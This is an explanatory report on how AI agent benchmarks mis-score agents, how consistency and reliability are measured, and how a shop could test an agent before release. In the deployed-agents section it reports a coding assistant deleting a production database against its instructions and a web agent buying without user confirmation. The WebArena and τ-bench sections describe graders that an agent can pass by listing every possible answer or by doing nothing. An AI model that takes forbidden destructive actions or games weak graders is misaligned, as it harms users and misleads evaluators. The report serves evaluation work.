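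Agents sometimes fail a benchmark task because the benchmark itself is faulty. One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and was still marked as failing. Another agent had to report a computer's battery level, but the test machine had no battery data. The rate of such faults ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 5 of 23 on WebArena. With so few runs, WebArena's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

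Benchmarks can also become outdated. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Such defects are still common. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight more benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and it couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

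### Corrections to WebArena and τ-bench

WebArena, the benchmark IBM used to test its repairs, has grading errors that can raise or lower an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Its text matching ignores extra text in an answer, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. On tasks where the right answer is "N/A", its LLM judge accepts an empty reply.

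Incorrectly recorded failures appear to be more common. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes a review of 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed. About 134 had a wrong label, an ambiguous description or a grading problem. That is about a fifth of the 684 tasks the agents attempted, so even a perfect agent would score only around 80%. At least 19 of the faulty tasks were on GitLab, the part of the benchmark that IBM used.

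Several teams have corrected WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, changed the labels of 71 tasks, including a label that gave 24 orders when the correct number was 21. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, replaced the loose text matching and added checks of the websites' stored data. For the one agent tested, it reduced cases of correct results being scored as failures by about 11%.

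*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a procedure in which people recheck every failed run. They may change a failure to a success only if evidence such as the site's data or a screenshot shows that the agent met the requirements, and they publish the scores from before and after the recheck. The procedure can only raise a score, because nobody rechecks the passes. A team that wants an unbiased estimate has to recheck a sample of both passes and failures.

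τ-bench needed similar work. Of its 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known errors, according to the Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for that set. (HAL is a university leaderboard for agents.) The errors include wrong answer keys and policies that contradict each other. Some tasks refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible.

The maintainers later fixed more than 75 tasks in a 2026 release that also added banking tasks, according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. Zhang and colleagues' audit of τ²-bench probably came after these fixes, because it included banking tasks. It still found weak graders in 57 of 146 tasks. In 33 of these, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that was slightly wrong. In the other 24, doing nothing left the database in the state that the grader checks for. An idle agent may still fail some of those 24 tasks, because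 the benchmark also checks for expected actions.

If a task's answer key is wrong and every run fails, the scores before and after a repair drop by the same amount, and part of any real gain stays hidden. A repair that changes the form of an answer is a bigger problem for the comparison. IBM edited CUGA's question-answering prompt, and WebArena compares many answers with reference text, so more answers might match if the new prompt merely made them shorter. IBM could check this by having people grade a sample of runs from before and after the edits without knowing which were which.

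### Success once and success every time

Even a perfect grader leaves open what an average means. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task, and each attempt is independent. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure whether agents succeed consistently. With *p* = 0.9, pass@3 is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and pass^3 is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The agent is the same in both cases. For refunds, where every attempt takes effect, pass^3 is the more informative figure.

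To estimate these numbers, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the five runs include a success. The tester then averages each measure over all the tasks.

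Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, while agent B always solves 90 of them and always fails the other 10.

| | Average success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If every customer makes one request, both agents fail one customer in ten. But the shop can use testing to find the ten tasks B fails and send those requests to its staff. A could fail on any customer's request, even one it handled correctly in testing.

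IBM's published figures don't show whether its repairs made CUGA more consistent. If pass@avg is the average over the same three attempts, Llama's pass^3 was between 20% and 29% before the repairs and between 13% and 30% after them, so it may have risen or fallen.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics, from how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

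| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use each type of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors |
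| | Environment | Success when fields have new names, formats or positions |
| | Prompt | Success when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | How often it is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between its confidence and the outcome |
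| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let *s* be the share of a task's runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of five succeed, and 0 if exactly half do. Each robustness metric is a ratio:

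robustness = success rate under the changed conditions / normal success rate

with a maximum of 1. The score for predictability uses only the Brier metric. With *c* for the agent's stated confidence in a run and *y* for the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), it is

predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score:

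safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. They ran each task five times, then faced reworded requests, altered tool formats and tool faults injected with a probability of 20%.

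Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

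The trend is flat partly because of how the metrics work. Suppose a model improves from a 10% chance of success on every task to 90%. Its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 72.9%, but its expected outcome consistency doesn't change, because (2 × 0.1 − 1)² and (2 × 0.9 − 1)² are both 0.64. An agent that refunded the wrong order every time would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy on purpose and acknowledge that other choices are possible. Their result is evidence that a higher average doesn't by itself make the remaining failures easier to anticipate, which is what the fifth premise requires. It doesn't mean that agents fail customers as often as they did in 2024.

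The study is also limited by its use of one harness per benchmark and an LLM judge for safety. The researchers turned off random sampling where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be with ordinary settings. The latest version corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so older citations of that score may be wrong.

The newest models in the study did not reliably improve outcome consistency on both benchmarks. The study did not test later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern has changed since mid-2026.

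### Deployed agents and real work

The sixth premise is the hardest to test because companies rarely publish failure rates from live use, though some failures become public. Rabanser and colleagues list three cases in which an agent that had seemed capable in internal assessments failed after release. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, bought something without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases prove that internal tests can miss serious faults, but not how often, because there is no matching count of successful runs.

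Tests of agents often leave out production conditions. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those covered security. They also point out that there is no accepted measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises an agent. Developers of conventional software can at least check which lines of code their tests ran.

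Production also changes after the test. A shop may move its database or rename a field, and its model provider may change how it runs the model, so the shop's refund agent could get better or worse without any edit to its harness. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many providers, continuously runs τ²-bench's airline tasks on the same services that its customers use. It treats each score as a joint result of the model and the provider, and uses the results to decide where to send requests.

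Epoch AI compared benchmark results with real work by giving models its own staff's tasks. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% against the standard for human work. They write that results can mislead because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and many measure progress against earlier AI rather than people.

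In November, the two companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results but far apart on its real tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on those tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

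A model can thus average 82% and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept, because a report with one serious mistake may earn most of the points and still need to be redone. The 17-point gap between the two models is less certain, because a few tasks could account for much of it if the November round was about as small as the first. The tasks also come from one research organization, so another company might find a different gap or none. This is a reason for each company to test models on its own work rather than rely on a general index.

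### Evidence for a production claim

To get direct evidence about production, the refund shop would run each of its test requests several times with the old and new versions before releasing a repair. The tests would include rephrased messages and tool errors, and the shop would compare pass^k as well as the averages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot.

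The shop then releases the repair in stages. At first, the new version only proposes refunds, and an employee approves each one. Later it handles a small, randomly chosen share of requests alone, while the old version handles the rest. Random assignment matters because a comparison of March with April would also reflect a holiday sale, a change of provider or a different mix of customers. The shop also has to measure the unsupervised stage separately, because employees catch wrong refunds in the first stage and so keep the incident rate low however often the agent errs. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

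Detecting whether a repair worked takes more test cases than most benchmarks contain. Suppose the old version pays a wrong refund in 2% of requests and the repair halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 2,300 requests for each version, compared with the 204 tasks in IBM's test.

Complaints are a poor measure of the incident rate. The customer who received $38 instead of $54 may never notice, and a repair that makes the agent's messages more convincing could reduce complaints without preventing any wrong refunds. The shop therefore has to audit runs that nobody complained about.

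Suppose its checks flag 500 of 10,000 runs, and employees find 200 real failures among them. They also read a random sample of 200 unflagged runs and find four failures, or 2%. At that rate, the 9,500 unflagged runs would contain about 190 failures, which would bring the total failure rate to 3.9%, compared with 2% if only the failures found among flagged runs are counted. The estimate is rough, because four failures in a sample of 200 is consistent with anywhere from 50 to 480 failures among all the unflagged runs. Auditing both versions this way, with graders who don't know which version produced each run, would give a fair comparison.

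Actions that change something, such as a booking, deserve closer auditing than those that only read information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds and found that in τ-bench, each additional error in a changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail ones. For the refund shop, that means checking every `refund_order` call in the sample against the customer's message before reviewing the wording of replies.

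Incident counts also need to be broken down by severity. Otherwise, a repair that prevents 50 badly worded messages but causes one database to be deleted would look like progress. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It also adds recoverability and governability to the properties to test in agents that act on outside systems.

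Even a careful staged release can miss the worst failures. If a fault wipes the shop's order records once in 10,000 requests, it has only about a 21% chance of appearing in the 2,300 requests used to test the new version. A larger trial would be more likely to expose the fault, but the shop would lose its records in the process. It is safer to give the agent no tool that can delete them.
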